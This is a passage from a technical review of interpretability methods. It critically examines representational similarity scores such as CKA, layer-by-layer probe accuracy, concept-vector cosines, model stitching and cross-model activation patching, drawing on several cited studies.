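Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, a report on one entry, explains why very varied or strange images are a poor choice for making models disagree. When the images include dogs, cars and furniture, the differences between these groups survive centring and account for most of the variance. Since all the models are competent classifiers, they agree on the groups.

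*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) used only dog breeds, which exposed disagreements between architectures that the broad categories had hidden. Breeds are still categories, so this removes only the coarsest structure. In the other half of the challenge, the models with the lowest capacity had the highest CKA. The paper suggests that small models lack the capacity for distinctive representations, so they rely on the distinctions that any competent classifier must make.

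*Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, a Re-Align entry, offers another explanation. It reached an average CKA of 0.7294 mainly with closely related convolutional networks, and attributes the result to their similar architectures. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right, because a group of small models may also have similar architectures. The evidence is also preliminary, since Re-Align accepted five of seven reports after only a light review. The argument about broad categories is better supported, because it follows from the CKA formula.

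A larger study, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025), measured how well similarity scores carry over between datasets. It computed CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets, then correlated the model pairs' scores on one dataset with their scores on another, for every two datasets. The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The scores often changed considerably, but model pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset tended to be relatively similar on another. Datasets of aircraft images and medical scans were among the exceptions.

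The training objective affected this consistency more than architecture or model size did. Scores carried over best between self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and worst between a model trained on labelled images and one trained on images paired with text. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie representations to particular categories, which may not appear in a new dataset. They also note that training objectives and training data varied together in their sample. For example, only models trained on image–text pairs had used the largest datasets, so the effect of the objective is hard to isolate.

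### Designing the inputs

A good set of inputs should make a shared concept and its likely rival explanations predict different results. Broad contrasts rarely do this. If the concept is "is an animal", sentences about wolves and sentences about interest rates also differ in topic, vocabulary and style, and two models could agree on any of these. A sentence about a jaguar in a river and one about a Jaguar in a garage are a harder test. If the inputs were all about dogs, "is an animal" would no longer vary, and the comparison would test whether the models share finer distinctions among animals.

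Surface form should be the same on both sides of the contrast. If most of the false statements in a dataset contain "not", a high score may show only that both models respond to negation. Researchers can include equal numbers of true and false statements both with and without "not", and match the two groups for token count, sentence structure and names. They can also build a similarity table for each hypothesis, as Dujmović and colleagues recommend for RSA generally. A table based only on length or shared words shows how much of a model's geometry these properties could explain.

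Pairs that differ only in the concept give the most control. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" share almost everything except their truth, and subtracting one statement's activation from the other's removes much of what they share. Across many such pairs, the average difference estimates the direction that marks truth. The researcher shouldn't centre these differences before comparing them, because that would subtract this direction. The statements in each pair also differ by a word, so the set should include pairs in which "Spain" makes the statement true.

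Before interpreting a high score or a peak, researchers should check which inputs produce it. They can drop each input in turn and recompute the score, then drop the 1% and 10% with the largest values along the first principal component, as Nguyen and colleagues did. Dropping single inputs may miss a group of similar outliers, since the rest of the group remains. If the score falls sharply, researchers should look at the dropped inputs before discarding them, because they may be examples of the concept being studied. For example, if ten sentences in a thousand are about animals, those ten could be the outliers.

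The researcher should then repeat the whole comparison on a second dataset in which the suspected confound is absent or reversed. If animal sentences were shorter than the others in the first dataset, they should be longer in the second. Dujmović and colleagues eliminated the confound in their experiments by removing the pixel, and the similarity disappeared. Scores vary a lot between datasets, so the second score need not match the first. The researcher should decide in advance which results should hold on both datasets, such as the peak's position or the ranking of model pairs, and choose the layer using the first dataset before looking at the second.

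## Reading probe accuracy layer by layer

A probe tests for one named property, such as "is an animal", whereas a similarity score compares whole sets of activations, even when researchers choose the inputs carefully. Researchers often train a probe at every layer, plot its accuracy against depth, and conclude that the model represents the property best, or even computes it, at the layer where accuracy is highest. This conclusion can be wrong for some of the same reasons that conclusions drawn from a similarity peak can be.

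### What a probe's accuracy establishes

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the model and records each sentence's activation h at one layer. The probe has weights w and a threshold b, and labels a sentence "animal" if w·h is greater than b. The simplest choice for w is the average activation of the animal sentences minus the average of the others, with b halfway between the two groups' average values of w·h. Logistic regression instead searches for the weights that make the correct labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights.

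The researcher then measures accuracy on sentences not used to fit the probe. This is essential because a linear probe on a layer with 8,192 dimensions can perfectly fit almost any labelling of 100 sentences, including a random one.

High accuracy on new sentences shows that a classifier of that kind can predict the property from the activations, for inputs of that kind. Whether a score counts as high depends on what it is compared with. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the standard cautions, Belinkov (2021) asks how to interpret a score of 87.8 on its own. It could be compared with the score from always guessing the most common label, with a probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network, or with a classifier trained directly on the task. The random copy matters because even random networks preserve a good deal of information about their inputs.

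A probe is also fitted after the model has finished training, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the property. Belinkov describes experiments in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a property never varied, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

#### Control tasks

A flexible probe may learn to do the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also trained probes on a control task. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary received a random label from the same 45 and kept it in every sentence. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising the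 label for each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

Their main results came from ELMo, and they also ran an untrained network on top of ELMo's starting word vectors:

| Activations | Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 1 | small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
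| ELMo layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The neural-network probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one, but it could memorise far more. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help.

Selectivity also reverses the order of the two ELMo layers, since layer 1 has higher accuracy but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes do slightly better on layer 1 because they can recognise individual words more easily there, and many words nearly always have the same part of speech. This is plausible, but the reversal doesn't show that layer 2 represents parts of speech better, because its real accuracy is 0.6 points lower than layer 1's. Layer 2 is more selective only because words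 are harder to identify there, which lowers its control accuracy by 6.0 points. On a second task, however, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe was slightly less selective at layer 2 (6.2 against 6.7).

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks of this kind don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best a probe can do is memorise each word's label. Belinkov adds that it is less clear how to build a control task for properties of whole sentences, since sentences rarely repeat.

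One solution is to design the control around the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict when activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another, would succeed. The activations came from chains of written reasoning, and patching worked more often with those from early in a chain, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on the real labels shuffled among activations from the same position. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so they were using information besides position.

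### Retrained probes and carried-over probes

"Probing across layers" can mean two different tests. In one, the researcher trains a new probe at each layer. This tests whether each layer contains the information, even if the activations are rotated from one layer to the next, because the new weights can adjust to the rotation. In the other, the researcher trains a probe once and applies it unchanged to another layer, language or model. This works only if the property lies along nearly the same direction in both sets of activations, so it tests for shared coordinates.

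Suppose half the sentences are about animals. At layer 10, their activations lie near (1,0) and those of the other sentences lie near (−1,0), with a little noise in both coordinates. A probe trained there has weights (1,0) and a threshold of 0. The table shows what happens at layer 11 in five cases. The last column is the cosine between the two layers' concept vectors, where a concept vector is the average activation of the animal sentences minus the average of the others.

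| Change between layers | Animals at layer 11 | Others at layer 11 | Retrained probe | Carried-over probe | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1,0) | (−1,0) | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Turn by 90 degrees | (0,1) | (0,−1) | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Second copy added | (1,1) | (−1,−1) | 100% | 100% | 0.71 |
| Reversal | (−1,0) | (1,0) | 100% | 0% | −1 |
| Shared offset of (3,0) | (4,0) | (2,0) | 100% | 50% | 1 |

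The 90-degree turn is the same as the earlier quarter turn, except that it happens between two layers. A probe trained on the first layer falls to chance on the second, but probes retrained at each layer reach 100% accuracy at both, so someone who saw only the retrained probes would miss the change.

The last row shows why chance accuracy isn't enough to show that the direction has turned. The direction is unchanged, but the offset pushes every sentence above the threshold, so the probe labels them all "animal". Subtracting each side's average activation before applying the probe prevents this if both sides have the same mix of labels. Reporting AUROC also helps, since it doesn't depend on a threshold. It would be 1 for the offset, 0.5 for the turn and 0 for the reversal.

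How strongly a probe's successful transfer supports a shared concept depends on what the two sets of representations already have in common. Transfer between neighbouring layers is unsurprising because the later layer receives the earlier layer's residual stream. To rotate a concept's direction by 90 degrees, the later layer would have to cancel the old component exactly. Adding a second copy in a new direction is easier, and the old probe then still works.

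Languages don't inherit activations from each other in this way, so a probe that works on French after training only on English is better evidence of shared coordinates. Even then, the probe may have learned something else that translation preserves, such as sentence length, unless the French test set reverses that feature's correlation with the label.

### Why accuracy flattens out

Probe accuracy often rises through the early layers and then stays roughly level. The residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote, so once one layer has made a property readable, a probe can usually read it from later layers too. So the layer where the probe is most accurate may come long after the layer where the property formed.

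Accuracy can rise again at a later layer even if that layer adds no information about the property. Suppose the averages for animal and non-animal sentences lie one standard deviation on either side of the probe's threshold. The probe is then right 84% of the time. If a later layer only halves the unrelated variation along the probe's direction, accuracy rises to 98%.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) provides a well-controlled example of a plateau. The study gave Llama 3.3 70B 100 requests with mildly objectionable framing, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. The model answered 42 with a clarifying question. The study used a probe to predict whether the model would do so from the activation at the last token of the prompt. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two kinds of reply so that chance is 0.5, was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20.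 From layer 36 to layer 76 it stayed between 0.83 and 0.87, with a peak of 0.866.

With 100 prompts, each of these scores has a standard error of about 0.04, so the position of the peak within the plateau means very little. The plateau covers half of the model's 80 layers. We can be much more confident that the probe performs better than chance. Jalal-Kamali shuffled the labels 200 times at each layer and repeated the whole fitting procedure each time, and from layer 16 onwards the real accuracy was higher than in every shuffled run.

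The shuffles can't show whether the probe detects the model's upcoming decision or just a property of the prompts. To test this, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had produced none of the replies. It still reached 0.72, probably because ambiguous requests invite clarifying questions and any competent model represents ambiguity. The small model's probe thus achieved more than half of the large model's advantage over chance. The remaining margin of about 0.14 could reflect the large model's own decision, but Jalal-Kamali acknowledges that the large model may also represent the prompts in more detail. A model of similar size that answered all the requests directly would be a stricter control.

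#### Two questions about syntax, two peaks

Even closely related properties can peak at different layers. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, studied 13 language models with structural probes. A structural probe learns a linear map under which the squared distance between two words' activations predicts how many steps apart they are in the sentence's grammatical tree. The researchers trained one at each layer on ordinary annotated sentences, then applied it without further fitting to questions such as:

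- "What did she see him eat?"
- "What did she expect him to eat?"
- "What did she think he ate?"

They used the first type as a baseline and measured how much the distance between "what" and the subject of the second verb ("him" or "he") changed in each of the other two types. The two changes did not peak at the same layer in any of the 13 models.

These are peaks in effect size, not accuracy, but they make it just as hard to name "the syntax layer". The mismatch doesn't show that a model handles the two constructions in different layers. If every model had 30 layers and each peak fell on one of them at random, there would still be a 64% chance that no model had both peaks on the same layer. Two broad plateaus with added noise could produce this result, and so could two sharp peaks at different depths. The distance between the peaks would help distinguish these cases.

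Chen and Chin call reporting only the peak opportunistic, so they report the share of layers with a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction. For the third type of question, the median share was 94%. Reporting the share avoids an arbitrary choice of layer, but neighbouring layers are not independent, as in a similarity plateau.

### Does the steepest rise do better?

A plateau can hide where a property formed, so an alternative is to look for the point where the curve climbs fastest. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach because high accuracy may only mean that the stream has retained the concept from many layers earlier. They average the probe score, w·h, over sentences that have the property and pick the layer where this average rises most from one layer to the next. They call it the "belief layer" and interpret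 it as the place where the model is actively constructing the concept. They also require this layer to be near the top of the accuracy curve.

They trained probes for four concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Each cell gives the layer that the rule picked and the probe's accuracy there:

| Model | Truthfulness | Reasoning | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | layer 14 (88.2%) | layer 15 (87.6%) | layer 21 (80.1%) | layer 22 (90.0%) |
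| Llama-3.2-1B | layer 1 (55.2%) | layer 9 (76.5%) | layer 15 (63.0%) | layer 14 (90.9%) |

Their case against peak accuracy is sound, but the results don't support using the steepest rise instead. For toxicity in Gemma, the steepest rise is at layer 22. Yet when they traced what contributed to the probe's score, most of the signal came from two first-layer features that responded to insults and swear words. Each appeared in about half of the prompts. Probes could also detect toxicity from early layers. If the model constructs a concept of toxicity at layer 22, that concept must be something beyond what the probe was already detecting.

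For truthfulness in Llama, the rule selects layer 1, where the probe is right 55.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A steep rise in accuracy there can't show where the concept forms, because the probe barely detects it at that layer. Palit and colleagues also tested removing features only at the layers their rule had selected, so they have no comparison with the most accurate layers.

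The average score is a poor measure of formation because it includes the shared offset. Suppose that at layer 12, animal sentences score 6 on average and others score 4. At layer 13, the offset grows and they score 10 and 8. The animal average has risen by 4, but the gap between the groups is still 2 and the probe is no more accurate. An offset may also have affected the reasoning probe in Gemma. All the test prompts had negative scores at layer 15, averaging −21.44, even though the probe's accuracy was 87.6%. Palit and colleagues interpret the negative scores as the absence of a reasoning signal, but a large negative offset would also produce them.

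A better curve would plot the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread within each group. This removes the offset and prevents a general increase in the length of the residual stream vectors from looking like a stronger concept. Researchers can also test a probe trained at a late layer on earlier layers. Suppose a probe trained at layer 20 is at chance up to layer 13 and 95% accurate from layer 14, after correction for offsets, while probes trained separately at each layer reach 95% from layer 8 onwards. Together, the two results show that the information was readable at layer 8, but that layer 14 wrote it in the direction still present at layer 20.

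### Comparing concept vectors

Instead of carrying a probe over, researchers often compute the cosine between two concept vectors, such as those from two layers or two languages. A high cosine suggests that the concept lies along a similar direction in both. The cosine is a less direct test than a carried-over probe because it doesn't account for the spread of the activations. For example, suppose the means of two groups lie four standard deviations on either side of the threshold, and the noise is equal in all directions. A probe whose direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the right one still puts each mean two standard deviations from the threshold and is 98% accurate.

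The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The standard deviation is about 0.02 for Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, and 0.01 for Llama 3.3 70B, which has 8,192. By this standard, even a cosine of 0.1 looks unusually large.

But concept vectors are averages of activations, and activations don't vary equally in all directions. If the labels were meaningless, two concept vectors from separate sentences would have a typical cosine of about

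$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\beta}}$$

in size, where β is the effective number of dimensions from the chance level of CKA. With 20 effective dimensions, that is 0.22. At the layers where Holmström and colleagues found two components with 98% of the variance, it would be about 0.7, with either sign. The appropriate chance level therefore comes from shuffling the labels and recomputing both vectors, rather than from drawing random directions.

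Low cosines also need checking, because the analysis itself can produce them. Palit and colleagues subtracted from each concept direction its overlap with the preceding ones, which makes vectors orthogonal whatever they were before. They then report that no two directions had a cosine above 0.069 in absolute value, and conclude that the model itself keeps the concepts nearly orthogonal.

#### Shared prompts

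Cosines can be high because the two vectors come from the same prompts. Suppose a researcher estimates an "animal" vector and a "vehicle" vector, and uses the same neutral sentences as the contrast for both. Let a, c and n be the averages for animals, vehicles and neutral sentences, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Then

$$\cos(a-n,\;c-n)=\frac{n\cdot n}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}}=0.5$$

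The two concepts have nothing in common, and the whole cosine comes from the neutral sentences. Using different neutral sentences for each vector won't help if both sets share a style that the animal and vehicle sentences lack.

The same thing happens when a researcher compares two layers using the same prompts. Each estimated vector is the true concept vector plus an error from the peculiarities of those prompts. With m prompts per group, the expected squared length of the error is 2V/m, where V is the total variance within a group. If V is 25 times the squared length of the concept vector and m is 50, the error is about as long as the concept vector. Because the residual stream carries each prompt's peculiarities forward, the errors at the two layers may be nearly identical. The estimated vectors would then have a cosine of about 0.5 even if the true vectors were at right angles.

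Using separate prompts for each layer removes this inflation but creates the opposite problem. If the true directions were identical, the independent errors would reduce the cosine from 1 to about 0.5. Researchers can correct for this by splitting the prompts into halves A and B and computing a vector on each half at both layers:

$$\frac{\cos(v_1^A,\,v_2^B)}{\sqrt{\cos(v_1^A,\,v_1^B)\;\cos(v_2^A,\,v_2^B)}}$$

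The denominator measures how similar each layer's vectors from the two halves are. In the example, all three cosines are 0.5, so the corrected value is 1. The correction is unreliable if the cosines in the denominator are close to 0.

Jalal-Kamali reports such a comparison for a single layer. Two concept vectors for clarifying questions, each estimated at layer 40 from a different half of the 100 prompts, had a cosine of 0.82. Vectors from different layers would be unlikely to exceed that unless they were estimated from shared prompts. The 0.82 shows that the estimate is stable, but not which property the vector represents. If clarifying questions coincide with ambiguous prompts in both halves, a vector for ambiguity would be just as stable.

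The cosine also depends on how the vector is fitted. When Jalal-Kamali used ridge regression, which adjusts the weights for correlations between dimensions, the vectors from the two halves had a cosine of only 0.29, but they separated new prompts about as well as the difference of averages did. Two probes for the same property can therefore work while pointing in quite different directions. This makes a low cosine between fitted weights weak evidence that two layers represent a property differently.

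To compare concept vectors from separately trained models, the researcher first has to fit a rotation between the two spaces, as for any paired cosine. If the fit uses the same labelled sentences as the concept vectors, the vectors may align only because of the fit. Fitting the rotation on unrelated sentences before comparing the vectors tests whether a map that works for the rest of the space also aligns the concept vectors.

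## Testing whether similar representations do the same work

Similarity scores and probes describe a layer's activations, but a network's answers also depend on what later layers do with those activations. Networks can therefore behave differently despite having the same representational geometry, or alike despite having different geometries. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out when each can happen, using networks simple enough to analyse completely.

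### Same answers, different geometry

Their networks are linear and have two layers of weights. An input x produces the hidden activation $h = W_1x$, and the output is $W_2h$. As in the earlier argument for CCA, the readout can undo any invertible matrix Q applied to the hidden activations:

$$W_2W_1=(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)$$

Suppose four sentences differ in two properties. The values a = (1, 1, −1, −1) mark whether each sentence is about an animal, and b = (1, −1, 1, −1) mark whether it is long. Three networks receive both properties as input:

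| Network | Hidden activation | Readout | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10a, b) | 0.1 × first coordinate | a (animal) |
| B | (a, 10b) | first coordinate | a (animal) |
| C | (a, 10b) | 0.1 × second coordinate | b (long) |

A and B give the same output for every sentence, but their CKA is 0.02. B and C have identical hidden activations and a CKA of 1, but one detects animals and the other detects long sentences.

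Braun and colleagues used this freedom to choose weights that arranged the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant without changing any output. In a nonlinear network trained to recognise handwritten digits, they rearranged the activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted digit for any training image.

Geometry and function become tied when a network has to solve its task economically. Among all the networks that solve a task, Braun and colleagues consider those that minimise

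$$\|H\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2$$

where H contains the hidden activations for all inputs. This total is about 404 for network A and 405 for network B. The lowest possible total for the animal task is 4. To reach it, a network has to drop sentence length entirely and represent "animal" along a single direction, with values of 0.71 and −0.71. The direction can be any at all, but the dot products between sentences are fixed, so any two of these networks have a CKA of 1.

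The same networks are the most robust to random noise in their weights. Noise in $W_2$ does more damage when the hidden activations are large, and noise in $W_1$ does more damage when the readout weights are large. Neither robustness to input noise nor good performance on new data constrains the geometry in this way.

Even among the most economical networks, geometry doesn't fully determine function. A network that outputs −a, for "not an animal", has the same dot products between sentences as one that outputs a. Networks can also be economical in different ways. Minimising the weights of both layers, but not the activations, fixes a geometry that partly reflects the inputs, so two economical networks with the same function may still have somewhat different geometries.

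These results show what is possible, but not how often trained networks resemble A and B. Training from small random weights tends to find economical solutions, and the digit network's geometry reflected the ten digits before the researchers rearranged it. So there is some reason to expect similar tasks to produce similar geometry in practice, although this is not guaranteed.

### Networks that score alike but behave differently

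Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, changed how networks divide work among their units and checked whether similarity scores noticed. They trained 20 small networks to recognise handwritten digits in the ordinary way. They trained another 20 with a penalty that pushed units preferring the same digit to respond alike. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate, but units in the second group were more specialised. The similarity scores below compare each group with the ordinary networks:

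| Measurement | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity in how units are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Overlap between the units that different digits rely on | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred images | 0.318 | 0.282 |

The two groups did not differ significantly on RSA, CKA or Procrustes similarity, but did on the other three measurements. The overlap comes from attribution, which uses gradients and activations to estimate how much each unit contributes to an output.

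CKA and Procrustes similarity unsurprisingly did not detect the change, since both ignore rotation, and a rotation can turn units that each respond to one digit into units that each respond to several. In recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, Bertram and colleagues also found that a well-chosen 5% of neurons could score nearly as high as the whole population, so we may learn little from a high score about what the other neurons do.

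Bertram and colleagues conclude that the two groups have fundamentally different internal architectures, but the groups' behaviour differed only modestly. The penalty directly rewarded specialisation, so the smaller overlap is close to its intended effect. The difference on blurred images is more independent evidence, but it is only 3.6 percentage points, at a level of blur where both groups misclassify more than two-thirds of the images.

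Models can also have similar representations but behave differently when researchers haven't tried to produce that mismatch. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, studied adversarially robust image models, which developers train on images altered to cause mistakes. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, more robust models had more similar activations in the layer before the output, but they classified images the same way less often.

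For the most robust models, the researchers split the images by whether the two models in each pair gave the same answer. The activations were more similar on images where the models disagreed, as measured by CKA, Procrustes distance and a topology-based measure. Nearest-neighbour overlap was lower for these images, but by less than one neighbour out of ten. With uncorrected CKA, a comparison like this needs groups of equal size.

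The disagreements seem to have come from the output layers. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced these layers with new ones, all trained in the same way, the robust models agreed more often, even though they became less accurate. The exception was a group of pairs that included one small, poorly performing model. In most pairs, then, the activations were similar enough to support the same answers, but the original output layers had used them differently.

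### How closely scores track behaviour

Individual mismatches don't show how reliable similarity scores are overall. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) built the first systematic benchmark of that reliability in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*. They produced many versions of a network, for example by changing its random starting weights or deleting principal components from its activations. They measured how much the versions differed in function, such as in probe accuracy or accuracy on a different kind of data. A good measure should give lower similarity to versions that differ more in function, so they judged each measure by its rank correlation with the functional differences.

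Procrustes distance, an old and simple method, did surprisingly well. CKA did worse at detecting deleted components, and in some settings every measure failed.

CKA did better in later work. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared eight similarity measures with a range of behavioural measures on vision networks. Procrustes distance and linear CKA agreed most closely with the behavioural measures. Linear predictivity, which is how well a linear regression predicts one network's activations from another's, agreed with them only moderately. Braun and colleagues' analysis may explain this, because linear predictivity in their networks depended mainly on whether each network kept information irrelevant to the task, and much less on whether the two computed the same function.

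Networks with more similar representations therefore do tend to behave more alike, but the link is weak enough to have many exceptions. It also varies with the type of network, the behaviour and details such as normalisation. Suppose, for illustration, that similarity scores and behavioural similarity have a correlation of 0.5. If we compared two pairs of networks, the pair with the higher score would also behave more alike about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance. Scores with that correlation are useful for ranking a large collection of models, but they are weak evidence about any one pair.

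### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching tests directly whether one network can use another's activations. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects it with similarity scores by showing that kernel alignment, a family of scores that includes CKA, can bound the error of a stitched network. The usual procedure, as Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) describe it in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, has four steps:

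1. Cut both networks at a chosen layer. Keep the early layers of one (the front model) and the late layers of the other (the end model), and freeze their weights.
2. Insert a small map between them. This is usually affine, meaning that it multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant.
3. Train only the map. The target can be the correct labels, the end model's own outputs or the end model's own activations at the cut.
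4. Run the stitched network on new inputs, and measure its accuracy or how closely its predictions match the end model's.

Success shows that the front model's activations contain what the end model's late layers need, in a form an affine map can convert. Networks A and B pass the test perfectly despite a CKA of 0.02, because the map only has to shrink one coordinate and stretch the other.

The map can also succeed by doing something that neither network did. Suppose the front model is A, the end model is C, and the target is the correct label for "animal". If the map sends A's first coordinate to C's second coordinate, C's readout, which used to output sentence length, labels every animal correctly. The stitched network's perfect score doesn't show that C used the concept.

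Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) found this problem in image networks in *Functional alignment can mislead*. Athanasiadis and colleagues recount that networks trained to rely on different cues, such as colour, appeared highly compatible when stitched. Stitched networks could also use cues that neither original network had learned.

Athanasiadis and colleagues reproduced the first problem with a front model trained on images that each contained a coloured pixel indicating the class. This model did barely better than chance on ordinary images. When they stitched its deeper layers into an end model trained on ordinary images, the stitched model still agreed closely with the end model on images containing the pixel, whichever target they used to train the map. By that depth, the front model had probably turned the pixel into a representation of the class, so the map only had to translate between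 two sets of class labels.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* suggests stitching from an untrained network to measure how much the map contributes. If this works almost as well as stitching from a trained network, the original result is poor evidence that the trained networks have much in common.

#### A stricter version

Athanasiadis and colleagues propose training the map on a different set of images. For each original image, they start with random noise and adjust it until the front model's activations at the cut nearly match those for the original. The end model may still respond to the two images very differently.

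The researchers train the map on the generated images, with the end model's responses as the target, and then test it on ordinary images. If both models rely on similar features, a generated "cat" contains the features the end model uses to recognise a cat, and the map learns a useful translation. But if the front model relies on a single pixel, a generated "cat" may contain little more than that pixel, which makes the end model's responses poor targets. In the experiment with the pixel-trained model, agreement quickly fell to chance as the cut moved deeper.

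This version works only if the target comes from the end model. When the researchers used the correct labels instead, the pixel model still appeared compatible, because the training didn't depend on how the end model responded to the generated images.

The stricter test also revealed differences between robust and ordinary image models that standard stitching had rated as similar. Two robust models remained more compatible with each other than any other combination. Agreement also fell between ordinary models trained from different random starting weights, but this is harder to interpret because the models may have learned to rely on different features, or the end model may have responded erratically to images made from noise. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no independent standard of functional similarity exists to settle such questions. They also tested only image classifiers.

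### Patching between separately trained language models

Another way to stop the map from learning the task is to fit it on different data. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) did this with Goldfish, a family of small language models each trained on a single language. The English and German models share an architecture but have separate weights, vocabularies and training texts. Across 36 pairs of languages, the average CKA at the last layer was 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 for shuffled ones.

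For each layer, the researchers fitted a Procrustes rotation on about 4,000 pairs of translated sentences, then used it to search for the translations of about 1,000 other sentences. At the last layer, the nearest activation in the other model belonged to the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. An affine map had a lower squared error but found the correct translation 81% of the time.

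These results concern geometry, so Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the receiving model could use the rotated activations. They adapted a patching method that *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) had used between languages within one model. With 30 countries and their capitals, a typical test went as follows:

1. Run the English model on "The capital of France is" and record the activation at "France" at every layer.
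2. Run the German model on the equivalent German sentence about Japan.
3. At the German word for Japan, replace the activations with the rotated ones for France, from a chosen layer through to the last.
4. Check whether the German model gives "Paris" a higher probability than it did without the replacement.

The researchers tested 870 combinations of countries in each of five target languages: French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. The table shows how often the patch made the new country's capital more likely:

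| Source of the patch | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The receiving model's own activation for the new country | 76–98% |
| The English model's activation, rotated | 66–85% |
| Random activations with the English model's mean and covariance | about 50% |
| The English model's activation, not rotated | below 50% |

The rotated patches did nearly as well as patches from the receiving model itself, and the controls show that the rotation was essential. This is much stronger evidence of compatible representations than the CKA scores. The rotation also was not fitted to the test task, because the researchers fitted it on whole sentences and then applied it to single country names. That separation matters more than the simplicity of the map, since a rotation in 768 dimensions still has nearly 300,000 free parameters, about half as many as an affine map.

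The effect is smaller than some of the paper's wording suggests. Zhou and colleagues write that patches flip the German model's prediction to the English model's answer in most cases, but their measure requires only that the patch make that answer more likely. An increase in the probability of "Paris" from 0.1% to 0.2% would count as a success, even if "Tokyo" remained the top prediction. They also chose the first patched layer separately for each language to get the best results. With a fixed first layer, the success rate from English to German fell from 85% to 80%, still well above the 49% for random patches. The 870 combinations also reuse the same 30 countries, so they provide less precise evidence than 870 independent tests would.

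A random patch is also a lenient control, because it doesn't represent any country. Replacing the activation for "Japan" with a rotated activation for Italy would be a stricter control. If that made "Paris" more likely as often as the activation for France did, the patch would be conveying something like "a European country" rather than France in particular.

The rotation also worked for facts other than capitals. Between the English and German models, rotated patches did better than random ones on all seven types of fact that Zhou and colleagues tested. For the continent of a country, rotated patches succeeded 53% of the time and random ones 5%. For the author of a work, the rates were 47% and 17%. Because random patches don't always succeed half the time, the gap between the two rates is more informative than whether the first exceeds 50%.

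#### Where the effect is strongest

Each patch covered every layer from its starting layer to the last, so we can't tell from this experiment at which depth the models are most compatible. When Zhou and colleagues used rotations to find translations, accuracy peaked at layers 6 to 8 of 12, while CKA changed little with depth. This peak concerns geometry and may not match the depth where patches have the most effect.

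*Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, another study of Goldfish models, reports that patches had their strongest effects in early and intermediate layers. These patches shifted predictions in the expected direction without a learned map. This result is hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' finding that patches without a rotation did worse than random ones. Until someone explains the difference, the depth of the strongest effect remains uncertain.

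#### What a successful transfer adds

A successful transfer is evidence about how the receiving model uses a representation. If the model did not use the part of its activations that represents the country, replacing that part would not change its answers in the expected direction, however high the CKA. So if two models had the same geometry but used it differently, a successful transfer would be much less likely than a high similarity score. The evidence is strongest when the map comes from unrelated data and the patch changes only the answers that depend on the concept.

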